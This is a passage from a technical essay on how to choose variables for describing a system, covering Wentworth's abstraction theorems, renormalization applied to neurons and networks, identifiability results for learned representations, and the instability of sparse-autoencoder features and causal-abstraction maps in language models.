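Wentworth later gave a definition that doesn't use blankets, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). It starts with a list of variables and their joint probability distribution. You pick a variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given the other variables. You repeat this many times, picking a variable at random each time. The abstraction is the information about the original values that survives.

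For example, take the genomes of many randomly chosen people. If you throw one away and redraw it, the new genome will match the others wherever they all agree. Where a tenth of them have a mutation, the new genome has it with probability about a tenth. So the process preserves what human genomes have in common and loses what is peculiar to each person. The gear's rotation survives in the same way, because you can compute it from any patch of metal, and a redrawn patch has to rotate with the rest.

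This improves on the Telephone theorem because the same summary works for every sequence of nested blankets. If you can compute a quantity from each blanket in a sequence, redrawing a variable in one blanket doesn't change it, since you can still compute it from the next. The summary therefore includes the quantities that survive along either antenna beam, and nobody has to choose a direction first.

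The process still needs many variables. Suppose you measure a stick 10,000 times, each time with a typical error of 1 millimetre, and then repeatedly redraw the length and the measurements in turn. Each round shifts the average by about 0.01 millimetres in a random direction. The average drifts by about 0.1 millimetres after 100 rounds, but by about 10 millimetres after a million, when little of the original information remains. With infinitely many measurements it would never drift. So the result depends on whether you let the number of variables or the number of rounds grow first, and Wentworth leaves that problem to mathematicians. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, objected that the theorem is therefore no help with windows, because there are only finitely many.

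Wentworth answered in 2023 with *The Lightcone Theorem*, which holds exactly for finite systems. It applies to variables on a graph, where each depends directly only on its neighbours. Each of T rounds redraws some of the variables while holding their neighbours fixed, so an influence can travel at most one link per round. If two groups of variables are at least 2T links apart, only the starting values can have affected both, so the groups are independent given those values. In a row of 1,000 variables, any two groups at least 20 places apart are independent after ten rounds, given the starting values.

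But the starting values describe the system completely, so they don't summarize it. To get a summary, you have to discard whatever no longer affects the result after T rounds, and how to do this efficiently and approximately was still an open problem. T also acts as a measure of distance. At T = 0 you keep everything, and as T grows you discard more detail, so the finite theorem requires a choice of distance that the infinite one didn't. One reader worried that the result would also depend on where you draw the groups. Wentworth replied that he hoped different choices would give approximately the same summary once T was large enough, which is plausible for the gear but unproven in general.

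### The cut comes back

The result of redrawing still depends on how you cut the system into variables. In the tube from earlier, if you redraw the first particle's position given the second's, it lands on the same side, so the particles stay on that side however often you redraw. Now take the sum and difference as the variables, and suppose the difference is 0.4. If you redraw the sum, both particles are as likely to end up on the left as on the right, so a single redraw removes all information about which side they were on.

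Listing every variable twice causes the same problem here as it did for weak redundancy, because when one copy is redrawn, the other restores it. One remedy is to redraw several variables at once, but that requires choosing how many.

Wentworth's reply from locality applies here too, and the Lightcone theorem depends on locality even more, because its distances are the number of links between variables in a graph of local interactions. This works well for gears and gases. In a system where everything interacts with everything else, no two groups of variables are far apart on the graph, so the theorem has nothing to apply to.

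### Distance between copies

A reader objected that information at a distance seems to cover only how things look from outside, and gave the example of a nail. From across the room you can tell its shape and colour, but not that it is iron, since some mixture of other metals might look and weigh the same. If abstractions contain only what is relevant far away, they seem to leave out a thing's inner structure, and with it much of what people mean by "iron" or "diamond".

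Wentworth answered with the example of a tree species' DNA sequence. The sequence is hidden inside cells, but trees of the same species grow far apart and have roughly the same sequence, so one tree's DNA is informative about another's. The information travelled through time, along the chain of ancestors that connects the trees. The sequence also recurs in different cells of a single tree, and even a lone strand of DNA may persist for a long time. Wentworth accepts that if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree remained, much of its sequence would predict nothing far away and would stop being a natural abstraction.

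So whether a hidden detail counts as an abstraction depends on how many copies of it exist elsewhere, which is a fact about the world. The difficulty is finding the copies. You can read a tree's DNA sequence from any piece of it that contains cells, but not from a boulder or a litre of sea water. The redundancy therefore holds only over the right chunks, and choosing them seems to require already knowing what a tree is. Soares had the same worry about defining "window" as what you could infer about one window from all the others, and he wasn't sure whether the circularity was fatal.

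One way to avoid this circularity is to define distance by shared information, so that two parts of the world that predict each other well count as close, wherever they are. Researchers who study systems without a useful spatial layout already do something like this.

### Neurons grouped by correlation

The renormalization group is a method physicists use to find out how a system's description changes with scale. In its simplest form, you replace each block of neighbouring magnets in a grid with its average, and repeat. The grid shows which magnets are neighbours. Without a grid, you would have to choose among about 3 × 10^78 ways to divide just 100 variables into pairs. *Renormalization Group-Motivated Learning* (2023) concludes that trying them all is impractical, and that one option is to define a measure of proximity between the data points.

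Neurons are a good test because a neuron can connect to others far away and have little to do with the cell beside it. According to the review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), locality is unlikely to be a good guide to them. In *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), Leenoy Meshulam and colleagues analysed recordings of more than 1,000 cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. They grouped cells by how strongly their activity was correlated. They paired the two most correlated cells, then the two most correlated of those remaining, and so on until every cell had a partner. They then added up the activity within each pair and treated the sums as new cells. Repeating this gave groups of 4, 8, 16 and eventually hundreds of cells.

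The variance of a group's total activity would grow in proportion to the group's size K if the cells were independent, and as K² if they were perfectly correlated. The measured variance grows as K^1.4, with an uncertainty of 0.06 in the exponent. A group of 512 cells therefore has about 6,200 times the variance of a single cell, compared with 512 times for independent cells and about 262,000 times for perfectly correlated ones. Groups of weakly correlated cells should start to behave like independent cells as they get larger, but these groups don't. *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (2018) reports that the variance is consistent with a single power law across almost the whole range from 1 to 512 cells. Larger groups also change more slowly, and the review shows that a single correlation time for each size accounts for the difference.

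This method uses correlation in place of distance. A colleague pointed out to the team that the correlations place the cells in an abstract space, and that the procedure begins by averaging neighbours in that space. They thought it would be interesting to take the space more seriously as a way of recovering locality.

The groups can be fragile, though. Suppose four cells have correlations of 0.50 between A and B, 0.49 between B and C, 0.48 between C and D, and zero otherwise. The procedure pairs A with B and C with D. If the correlation between B and C rises to 0.51, it pairs B with C and leaves A and D together, although they are uncorrelated. Recording one extra cell that correlates strongly with A could also change the groups, so they depend on which cells the observer records.

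The exponent looks steadier, though its error bar comes from comparing quarters of one recording, which tests only one population under one set of conditions. In the coin-flip message, the plateau marked a particular range of distances. Here, groups of 8 are related to groups of 16 in the same way that groups of 256 are related to groups of 512, so no size stands out. If the neurons have a natural summary, the exponent is a better candidate than any particular group of cells.

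### Principal components

The other common route, principal component analysis, doesn't group variables. It finds the weighted combination of variables with the largest variance, then the one with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. You keep the first few and discard the rest. Serena Bradde and William Bialek connected this with renormalization in 2017. Physicists often describe a system as a sum of waves and coarse-grain it by discarding the shortest ones. Meshulam and colleagues explain that this amounts to keeping the leading principal components. In data without space, you can't rank components by wavelength, but you can still rank them by variance, so high-variance components take the place of long waves.

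This ranking depends on the units. The two weather stations from earlier have readings with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so the leading component weights them equally. If the second station reports in units a tenth of the size, its numbers become ten times larger, and the leading component becomes almost entirely the second station's reading. Changing one station's units is the kind of local re-description that leaves natural latents unchanged, so variance is a worse stand-in for distance than shared information. People often scale every variable to the same variance first, but that is another convention.

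The number of components to keep is a separate choice. *Generalized scale behavior and renormalization group for data analysis* (2020) explains that the method works well when a few components have much larger variances than the rest. Otherwise the cut-off is arbitrary, which is why the paper turns to renormalization. A gap between the large and small variances shows where to cut, as the plateau does in the coin-flip message.

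### Hidden geometry and diffusion in networks

A network, such as cities joined by roads, has a built-in distance between any two nodes, which is the smallest number of links connecting them. But in many networks, a few hubs connect to so many nodes that almost every node is only a few links from every other. Two groups of physicists have proposed other distances.

Guillermo García-Pérez, Marián Boguñá and M. Ángeles Serrano assume that each node has a popularity and a position on a hidden circle, and that two nodes are more likely to be linked if they are popular or close together on the circle. An algorithm estimates the positions that best explain the actual links. They then merge neighbours around the circle into larger nodes, and repeat. According to *Preserving spreading dynamics and information flow in complex network reduction* (2025), this reveals geometric scaling in real networks.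 Because the distances come from fitting a model, they are only as good as the assumption that the links depend on positions on a circle.

Pablo Villegas and colleagues use diffusion instead. Imagine putting a drop of ink on one node and letting it spread along the links. *Network Renormalization* (2024), a review, gives the mathematics. The network's Laplacian is a table L with each node's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked nodes and 0 elsewhere. The amounts of ink p then change as

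dp/dt = −L p

Two nodes count as near each other if ink diffusing from one reaches the other within a chosen time τ. A longer τ gives larger neighbourhoods, so τ sets the scale.

Sometimes the network's structure determines the scale. Suppose two groups of ten nodes are joined by a single link, and every node links to all the others in its group. Ink spreads evenly within a group in about 0.1 units of time, but takes about 6 units to even out between the groups. For a wide range of times in between, the two groups are the obvious parts, and using a hidden circle or a table of correlations would very probably give the same groups. Villegas and colleagues look for such scales by tracking how an entropy calculated from the diffusion changes with τ.

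Even "diffusion" has more than one meaning. With the Laplacian above, a node with 100 links starts to lose its ink 100 times as fast as a node with one link, whereas a random walker who takes one step per unit of time leaves every node at the same rate. Both models are reasonable, but they can differ in which nodes they place close to a hub.

A recent comparison suggests that such differences matter in practice. *Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization* (2026) tests three ways of merging nodes by how well they agree with the dynamics of random walks. One uses hidden geometry, one uses diffusion, and one uses a neural network designed to preserve the original network's eigenvalues. On a network of European roads, the geometric method scores about 0.20 when half or three quarters of the nodes have been removed, and above 0.8 when about 99 per cent have. The diffusion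 method starts high, drops and then recovers. The neural network's score falls from moderate to low and stays there. The paper reports that these patterns generalize to other networks.

Different scores at the same stage mean that the methods have merged different cities. The score takes random walks as the standard, so it doesn't show which grouping is right, and a method designed to preserve something else shouldn't be expected to do well on it. *Preserving spreading dynamics and information flow in complex network reduction*, as its title suggests, is about preserving how something spreads through the network. None of the three methods in the 2026 comparison uses the cities' locations. Merging the cities with the fewest kilometres of road between them would add a fourth distance to compare.

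## Finding variables in data and inside neural networks

The methods for neurons and road networks took a list of cells or cities as given and only determined which were close together. Machine-learning researchers often start with raw photographs or text and want an algorithm to find the variables. If data alone could determine the variables, nobody would have to choose them.

### What a pile of photographs leaves open

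Suppose a camera photographs a ball whose size z1 and brightness z2 vary independently. Each photograph x is an unknown function of these two hidden variables, x = g(z1, z2). A learner that sees only the photographs looks for a model that would produce each photograph as often as the camera does.

Hidden variables are *identifiable* up to a kind of re-description if every model that fits the data perfectly has hidden variables that differ from the true ones only by a re-description of that kind. If the only freedom is to reorder the variables and flip their signs, the data determine the cut, because one learned variable must be the size and the other the brightness. If the axes can also be rotated, the learned variables might be the sum and difference of size and brightness, which is a different cut.

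In 2019, the machine-learning researcher Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, data can't identify the variables that generated them. They were studying *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn one variable for each independent source of variation. If the size and brightness of a ball in photographs are independent and follow identical bell curves, their sum and difference, suitably shifted and scaled, are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A model that uses these as its hidden variables and converts them back to size and brightness before drawing the ball produces exactly the same photographs. The same problem arises with other distributions, because you can stretch each variable's scale until it follows a bell curve, rotate the axes, and then undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the original distributions, but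 each one mixes all the old ones.

### What extra assumptions buy

The learner can do better if something restricts g. Suppose g is linear and the two variables are uniform, so that a plot of many pairs fills a square. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the sum is as large as possible, the difference must be zero. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to find the axes along which the variables are independent. It fails when both variables follow bell curves, because the plot is then a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

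Correlations over time can supply the missing information. Suppose the size has a correlation of 0.9 from one video frame to the next and the brightness has 0.5. Neither helps to predict the other, but the sum in one frame has a correlation of 0.2 with the difference in the next. Only the original axes therefore give variables that each evolve on their own. If both had a correlation of 0.9, correlations over time would no longer single out these axes.

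Interventions also help. If turning up a lamp changes the brightness but not the size, it changes only one of the original variables but both their sum and their difference. This favours size and brightness if the learner assumes that the lamp changes only one of the true variables. If the only available control always raised size and brightness by the same amount, the same reasoning would favour the sum and the difference, because only the sum would change. The choice of variables then depends on the available controls, as it did with the drugs for cholesterol.

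### Recovery up to a rotation

A 2026 theorem shows how much one popular kind of learning, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), can recover. A JEPA is a network that learns to give similar codes to related views, such as neighbouring video frames, without reconstructing the pixels. Trained only to do this, it could give every picture the same code. The LeJEPA version prevents this by also pushing the codes towards a Gaussian distribution.

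Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume that the hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians and that each changes between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. They prove that a code with as many entries as there are hidden variables minimizes the training objective exactly when

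h(z) = Qz

where h(z) is the code and Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The function g can be highly non-linear.

The proof splits any code into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ between two views, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, which are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 when ρ = 0.9. If a tenth of a code's variance is quadratic and the rest is linear, its correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.891, so training that makes the views agree as closely as possible removes the nonlinear parts.

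Nothing in the objective removes the rotation. Every rotated code is Gaussian and changes between views in the same way, because the assumption of a single ρ rules out the different speeds that would have helped identify the variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner loses nothing from the rotation if its costs don't depend on the direction of the axes, for example when it looks for the shortest path to a goal. But a household robot that must slide a cup without moving the knife beside it can't do so by changing one entry of a code that mixes their positions.

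Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds whose variables are independent and change by added noise, only those with Gaussian variables make every best code linear. In simulations with Gaussian variables, a linear function of the code recovered more than 99.9 per cent of their variance for up to 2,048 variables, and for 4,096 with larger training batches. In a simulated robot arm with two joints, the linear fit between joint angles and codes reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.95 when the angles were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. When the angles came from an arm pursuing goals, the overall fit never exceeded 0.5. The goal-directed angles broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their non-Gaussian distribution, but it shows that what a learner recovers can depend on how the data were collected, even with the same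 arm and camera.

Klindt and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the world's hidden variables are Gaussian. They argue that variables relevant to a task are often sums of many small ones, and such sums tend to be roughly Gaussian. The argument is plausible for temperature, but less so for whether a door is open.

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) resolve the rotation ambiguity by assuming instead that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same set of observed variables. Suppose pixel A depends only on size, pixel B on both size and brightness, and pixel C only on brightness, which makes four dependences. The sum and difference of size and brightness would each affect all three pixels, which makes six. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependences therefore recovers size and brightness, up to order and sign, provided that influences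 don't happen to cancel.

This is a real advance, but it takes the list of pixels as given. If the camera reported three generic mixtures of A, B and C, both size and brightness would affect all three, and the method couldn't separate them. The division into hidden variables therefore depends on how the observed variables were chosen. A defender can reply that the list of pixels isn't arbitrary, because each pixel responds to light from one small patch of the scene, but that is the argument from physical locality again.

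### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

Two training runs can learn the same internal code without recovering the hidden variables that produced the data. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is *statistically* identifiable if every successful training run gives the same code, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is *structurally* identifiable if the code also matches the hidden variables.

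Their main theorem concerns the code in a middle layer when every run ends up computing the same final output. Two runs' codes then agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to

√(2L + L²)

where the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The error is zero when distances are preserved exactly, but the bound loosens quickly. A distortion of 1 per cent already gives a factor of 0.14, and 10 per cent gives 0.46. Nelson and colleagues say the distortion is hard to measure in practice.

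They then use ICA to remove the rotation. In one pair of masked autoencoders (networks trained to fill in hidden parts of their input), the average mismatch was 0.197 of the code's diameter after the best reordering of the variables and 0.109 after the best rotation. ICA, which works on each network separately, reduced the mismatch to 0.145, about 59 per cent of the way from the reordering figure to the rotation figure. For two runs of a small language model, it got only 25 per cent of the way. So the axes ICA finds are partly reproducible, but much of the rotation remains.

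For the codes to match the world as well as each other, the true variables must also be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct its input perfectly. Nelson and colleagues need non-Gaussian variables while Klindt and colleagues need Gaussian ones, but their results don't conflict because they study different training methods. Still, ICA fails on an ideal LeJEPA code because the code is Gaussian. You can't tell from the data which assumption holds, so a researcher who wants the individual variables has to choose one.

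The recovered axes can still be useful. Nelson and colleagues took a network trained on microscope images of cells and used its codes to predict whether a particular gene had been disabled, testing on plates the classifier hadn't seen. For the gene MTOR, the average score was 0.690 with standardized codes, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rotation loses no information, but the classifier is built from decision trees that split on one variable at a time, so it works better when the relevant information lies along a few axes. The choice of axes would matter much less for a classifier that could weigh all the variables together.

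### Why single neurons are doubtful units

In a trained network, unlike in the outside world, researchers know all the equations and can record every variable exactly and set it to any value. If any system's structure could determine which variables should be used to describe it, one might expect a trained network's to do so.

A network's neurons come in layers, and each layer computes its values from earlier ones. This puts the layers in order, but the neurons within a layer have no spatial arrangement, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the computation. The obvious choice of variables is single neurons. In many layers the architecture favours this choice, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and adjusting the weights generally can't compensate for rotating the values before that step. Other parts of a language model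 have no such step. Its layers add to a shared list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and read weighted sums from it. If you rotated that list and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave almost exactly as before.

Even where the architecture favours neurons as variables, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (*polysemanticity*). A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if few of those concepts occur at once. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of their activations. If only one concept is present at a time, its direction identifies it, but no neuron corresponds to just one concept.

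### Dictionaries that depend on their size

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to find those arrows. It turns a list of activations x (the neurons' values at one moment) into a longer list f, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds x from it:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training minimizes the error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty for using many entries at once. Each entry of f is a *feature* with its own vector in activation space, and the full set of features is the dictionary. Many features each respond to one recognizable thing, such as a programming language or a famous person.

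Some researchers hoped that a big enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. The researchers trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sizes doubling from 768 features to 98,304. They also used two published dictionaries for a newer model.

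To test whether a dictionary was complete, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some features made it worse because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information. Others improved it, so the smaller dictionary was missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

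Large dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, whereas a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, even though "blue square" combines two simpler features. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152. It described the "Albert Einstein" feature as a mixture of science, famous people, German, astronomy and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time.

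The decomposition explains only about 55 per cent of the variation among the arrows, so it doesn't prove that the network itself builds Einstein out of those parts. But it does make the large dictionary a poor candidate for a list of indivisible units. The reconstruction errors don't point to a particular size either. They fall from 2.72 to 2.22, 1.89, 1.63, 1.46, 1.33, 1.21 and 1.14 as the dictionary doubles, with no plateau like the one in the coin-flip message. Leask and colleagues call the choice of size subjective and advise trying several to see which suits the task. They studied only two language models, and no very large dictionaries.

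### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Autoencoders of the same size can still learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features between runs. The same effect appeared in several layers of three language models. It was weaker with an older training method that penalizes the total size of the entries than with one that keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model truly uses.

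Counting features may overstate how much independent runs disagree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

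The unstable features also weren't random. The individual arrows changed from run to run, but the smaller region of activation space that contained them did not. Gerasimov and colleagues think this often reflects an ambiguity about which axes to use inside the region. If so, the runs disagree roughly as two LeJEPA codes can, by describing the same space along different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable dictionaries by pooling distinct features from several runs, without losing accuracy. Pooling makes the result more reproducible, but the pool contains many possible axes and gives no reason to prefer one set.

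This evidence suggests that a network determines much of what a dictionary finds, since independent runs agree on the most important features and on the regions where the others lie. But the network doesn't determine how finely to divide those regions, or along which axes.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

A researcher can also start with an algorithm and ask whether the network carries it out, instead of letting the units emerge from training. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory behind this approach as a common language for the field. The theory uses the idea of consistency between causal levels described earlier. The usual test is to run the network on two inputs, take the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds one of the algorithm's variables in the second run, and swap it into the first. If the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would, that supports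 the match between the network and the algorithm.

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first re-describe each layer with a reversible function, the *alignment map*, and swap the values of the new variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the result mentioned earlier, that an unrestricted reversible map can match any algorithm to any network, provided that both solve the task. The proof also assumes that there are at most countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps all the information about the input and could still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

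To see why, take one of their tasks, which gives the network four objects and asks whether "the first two are the same" and "the last two are the same" are both true or both false. One algorithm starts by checking the first pair. The layer's state still identifies the whole input, so the map can compute whether the first pair matches and store the answer in a variable of its own, even if the network never computes it. When an experimenter swaps that variable, the map has to turn the result back into a hidden state. It can output any state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. The researcher then credits the network with a calculation that the map performed.

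In practice, trained maps come close to this. On the four-object task, the algorithms that compare pairs matched the network's third layer poorly under a linear map but almost perfectly under a flexible non-linear one. Even when the network had random weights, the most flexible map reached over 80 per cent. The perfect match with an untrained language model described earlier was on the task of finishing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Flexible maps matched perfectly for all four sizes of model, although only the two larger models ever learned the task.

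Some matches still failed. An algorithm that copies the first object scored no higher than about 50 per cent under any of the maps, probably because the flexible map wasn't powerful enough. In the sentence task, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with new names. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Requiring a map to work on new kinds of input is therefore a useful check, but somebody has to decide which inputs count as new.

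### Who chooses the constraint

Restricting the map makes the test informative again. The strictest rule allows no re-description and treats neurons as the units. A looser rule allows linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the network's progress during training, as it should if the test measures what the network has learned.

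Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as support for linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Other researchers have found concepts that networks appear to store non-linearly, and a linear map would miss some of those. Sutter and colleagues recommend using a linear map when there is reason to think the features of interest are linear, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity.

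Linearity has a better defence than taste. A typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so whatever a linear map can extract is immediately available to the next layer. Information that only a complicated function could extract may be present without the network ever using it. The constraint is then based on how the network works and not on the researcher's preferences, much as locality justifies how a gas is divided up. But later layers can combine several non-linear steps, so the network could use information two layers on that the next layer can't extract. This defence therefore requires deciding how many steps away information can be and still count as available, which is a choice of distance.

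### Distance without space

Depth, the number of layers between two parts of a network, is the simplest candidate for such a distance. The complete state after each layer is a Markov blanket between the input and everything later, so the Telephone theorem applies. But Sutter and colleagues show that in a language model of the standard type with random initial weights, different inputs almost surely lead to different states at every layer, if you ignore rounding. The whole input then survives to any depth, and the theorem gives no summary of it. Information would disappear only if you added noise or limited what a reader can decode. Depth is also a poor guide to which parts interact, because the residual stream lets an early layer feed a much later one directly.

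Connectivity alone doesn't give a useful distance between neurons either. In a fully connected layer, every neuron sends a signal to every neuron in the next, so counting links puts every such pair at the same distance. You could treat stronger connections as shorter, but their strength depends on the scale chosen for each neuron's output. With ReLU, the most common non-linear function, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing what the network computes.

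Leask and colleagues treat two features as close if the cosine of the angle between their arrows is at least 0.7 in GPT-2, or 0.4 in the newer model. They chose these thresholds after exploring the data. For fairly similar arrows in the GPT-2 dictionaries, the angle predicts how strongly the two features' activity is correlated. That gives some reason to trust the angle as a measure of closeness, since the two could have been unrelated.

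Correlation, which the neuroscientists used for brain cells, has the advantage that it doesn't change if you rescale a neuron, but it does depend on the text you feed the network. A feature for legal language and a feature for Latin may rise and fall together over court rulings but be almost uncorrelated over medieval poetry.

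## Choosing what a summary must predict

Whether a summary leaves out the right details depends on what you will use it to predict. The definition of a natural latent specifies this only implicitly. The information bottleneck, a method from the theory of data compression, takes it as an explicit input. Some physicists have since tried to base this choice on the system itself, by requiring the summary to predict either the system's surroundings or its future.

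### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) begin *The information bottleneck method* by noting that Claude Shannon deliberately left out the question of which information matters when he founded information theory. Anyone who compresses speech therefore has to supply a distortion function, a rule for how bad it is to replace one sound with another. Tishby and colleagues point out that choosing this rule arbitrarily means choosing arbitrarily which features to keep.

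Their alternative is to name a second variable, Y, that the summary must help to predict. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) explains that Y's correlations with the data implicitly define the features worth keeping, which is why Y has the name *relevance variable*. Let X be the detailed data and T the summary, a possibly random function of X. The best T minimizes

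I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

I(T;X) is the number of bits T keeps about X, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits T provides about Y. One bit about Y is worth β (beta) bits of storage. If X is a recording of someone talking, choosing the transcript as Y gives a summary of the words, while choosing the speaker's identity gives a summary of the voice.

The smallest example has two independent fair coin flips, A and B, as X. Let Y be A, and let β be 2. A copy of A keeps one bit about X and gives one bit about Y, so it scores 1 − 2 = −1. A copy of both flips keeps two bits and still gives only one about Y, so it scores 0, the same as keeping nothing. A copy of B scores 1, which is worse than keeping nothing. The best summary is therefore A, as it is for every β above 1. If Y is B instead, the best summary is B. These two summaries share no information, although the flips and their probabilities are the same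 in both cases. If Y records whether the flips match, the best summary is that record, which shares no information with A alone or with B alone.

Choosing Y removes the need to choose a distortion function separately. Tishby and colleagues prove that the distortion from putting a microstate into a group depends only on how far its forecast for Y differs from the group's forecast. Two microstates that give the same forecast for Y can therefore be grouped without distortion, however much they differ in other ways.

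But β remains a choice. Suppose each of the two weather stations now records temperature and wind, which are independent. The stations' temperatures have a correlation of 0.9 and their winds 0.5, and all four quantities follow bell curves. If X is the first station's record and Y the second's, each quantity enters the summary only when β exceeds one over its squared correlation. Below 1.23 the best summary contains nothing. Between 1.23 and 4 it describes only the temperature, and above 4 it describes the wind as well. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, call β an ad hoc choice, which they consider acceptable for practical compression but not for representing the causal structure of a natural process.

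### The surroundings as the query

In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) divide a grid of small magnets into a block, a buffer around it and an environment beyond the buffer, and use the environment as Y. They choose the summary H, computed from the block, to have as much mutual information with the environment as possible. As in ordinary renormalization, they then replace every block with its H and repeat.

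Without the buffer, H would record short-range correlations, because a magnet just outside the block is correlated with the block's edge for the same reasons that neighbours inside the block are correlated with each other. Koch-Janusz and Ringel make the buffer about as wide as the block.

Their algorithm uses only samples of the grid, not the equations that govern it. Two neural networks learn the probability of each configuration of the block, alone and jointly with its surroundings. A third adjusts the rule for H to increase the estimated information.

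Koch-Janusz and Ringel tried the algorithm on models whose large-scale behaviour physicists already understand. In the Ising model on a flat grid, where neighbouring magnets tend to align, it weighted all four magnets of a two-by-two block equally, so that H follows their average direction. Physicists had long used this block rule. By repeatedly shrinking a grid with 128 magnets on a side, they located to within 1 per cent the temperature at which the model loses its overall magnetization. They also estimated an exponent that describes how far correlations reach near that temperature, and got 1.0 ± 0.15, where the exact value is 1.

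The dimer model is a harder test. In this model, dominoes are laid on a grid so that each covers two neighbouring points and no point is left over. The useful large-scale variables behave like an electric field rather than like dominoes, and they measure which way the dominoes are staggered in an area. Physicists found these variables by an indirect mathematical argument, while the algorithm found them from samples alone.

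Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added extra magnets to the dimer model, strongly coupled in pairs but unconnected to anything else. The pairs form a conspicuous pattern that has no bearing on anything far away, and the algorithm ignored them. An ordinary network of the same type, trained on the same data, learned the pairs when it had few units, because it was trained to reproduce the grid itself rather than to predict what lay beyond the buffer.

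With blocks of six by six magnets, H followed the magnets at the block's edge, not the average of the whole block. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also compare three rules for summarizing a long block in a single row of magnets. The best rule copies one end magnet. It gives about twice as much information about the environment as a vote between the two ends, while a vote of the whole block gives almost none. By symmetry, copying the magnet at the other end works equally well, and in a long block the two ends are nearly independent. So even with the surroundings as Y, two equally good one-bit summaries can share almost no information. If H may have two bits, it can copy both ends and the tie disappears, so the best summary also depends on how large H may be.

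The procedure also requires someone to choose the regions. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) divides the row of magnets into a block, a buffer, an environment and a remainder, each with its own length.

### When the buffer's thickness stops mattering

A defender can reply that the exact distance makes no difference once the buffer is thick. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is true for an important class of systems.

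Renormalization has its own notion of relevance, which doesn't mention information. Each large-scale quantity has a scaling dimension Δ, and the smaller Δ is, the further the quantity's correlations reach. The most relevant quantity is the one with the smallest Δ. Gordon and colleagues consider a system with short-range interactions on the surface of a long cylinder, with a buffer of length L_B between the block and the environment. If the cylinder's circumference is L, the squared strength of a quantity's signal across the buffer falls as

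exp(−4πΔ L_B / L)

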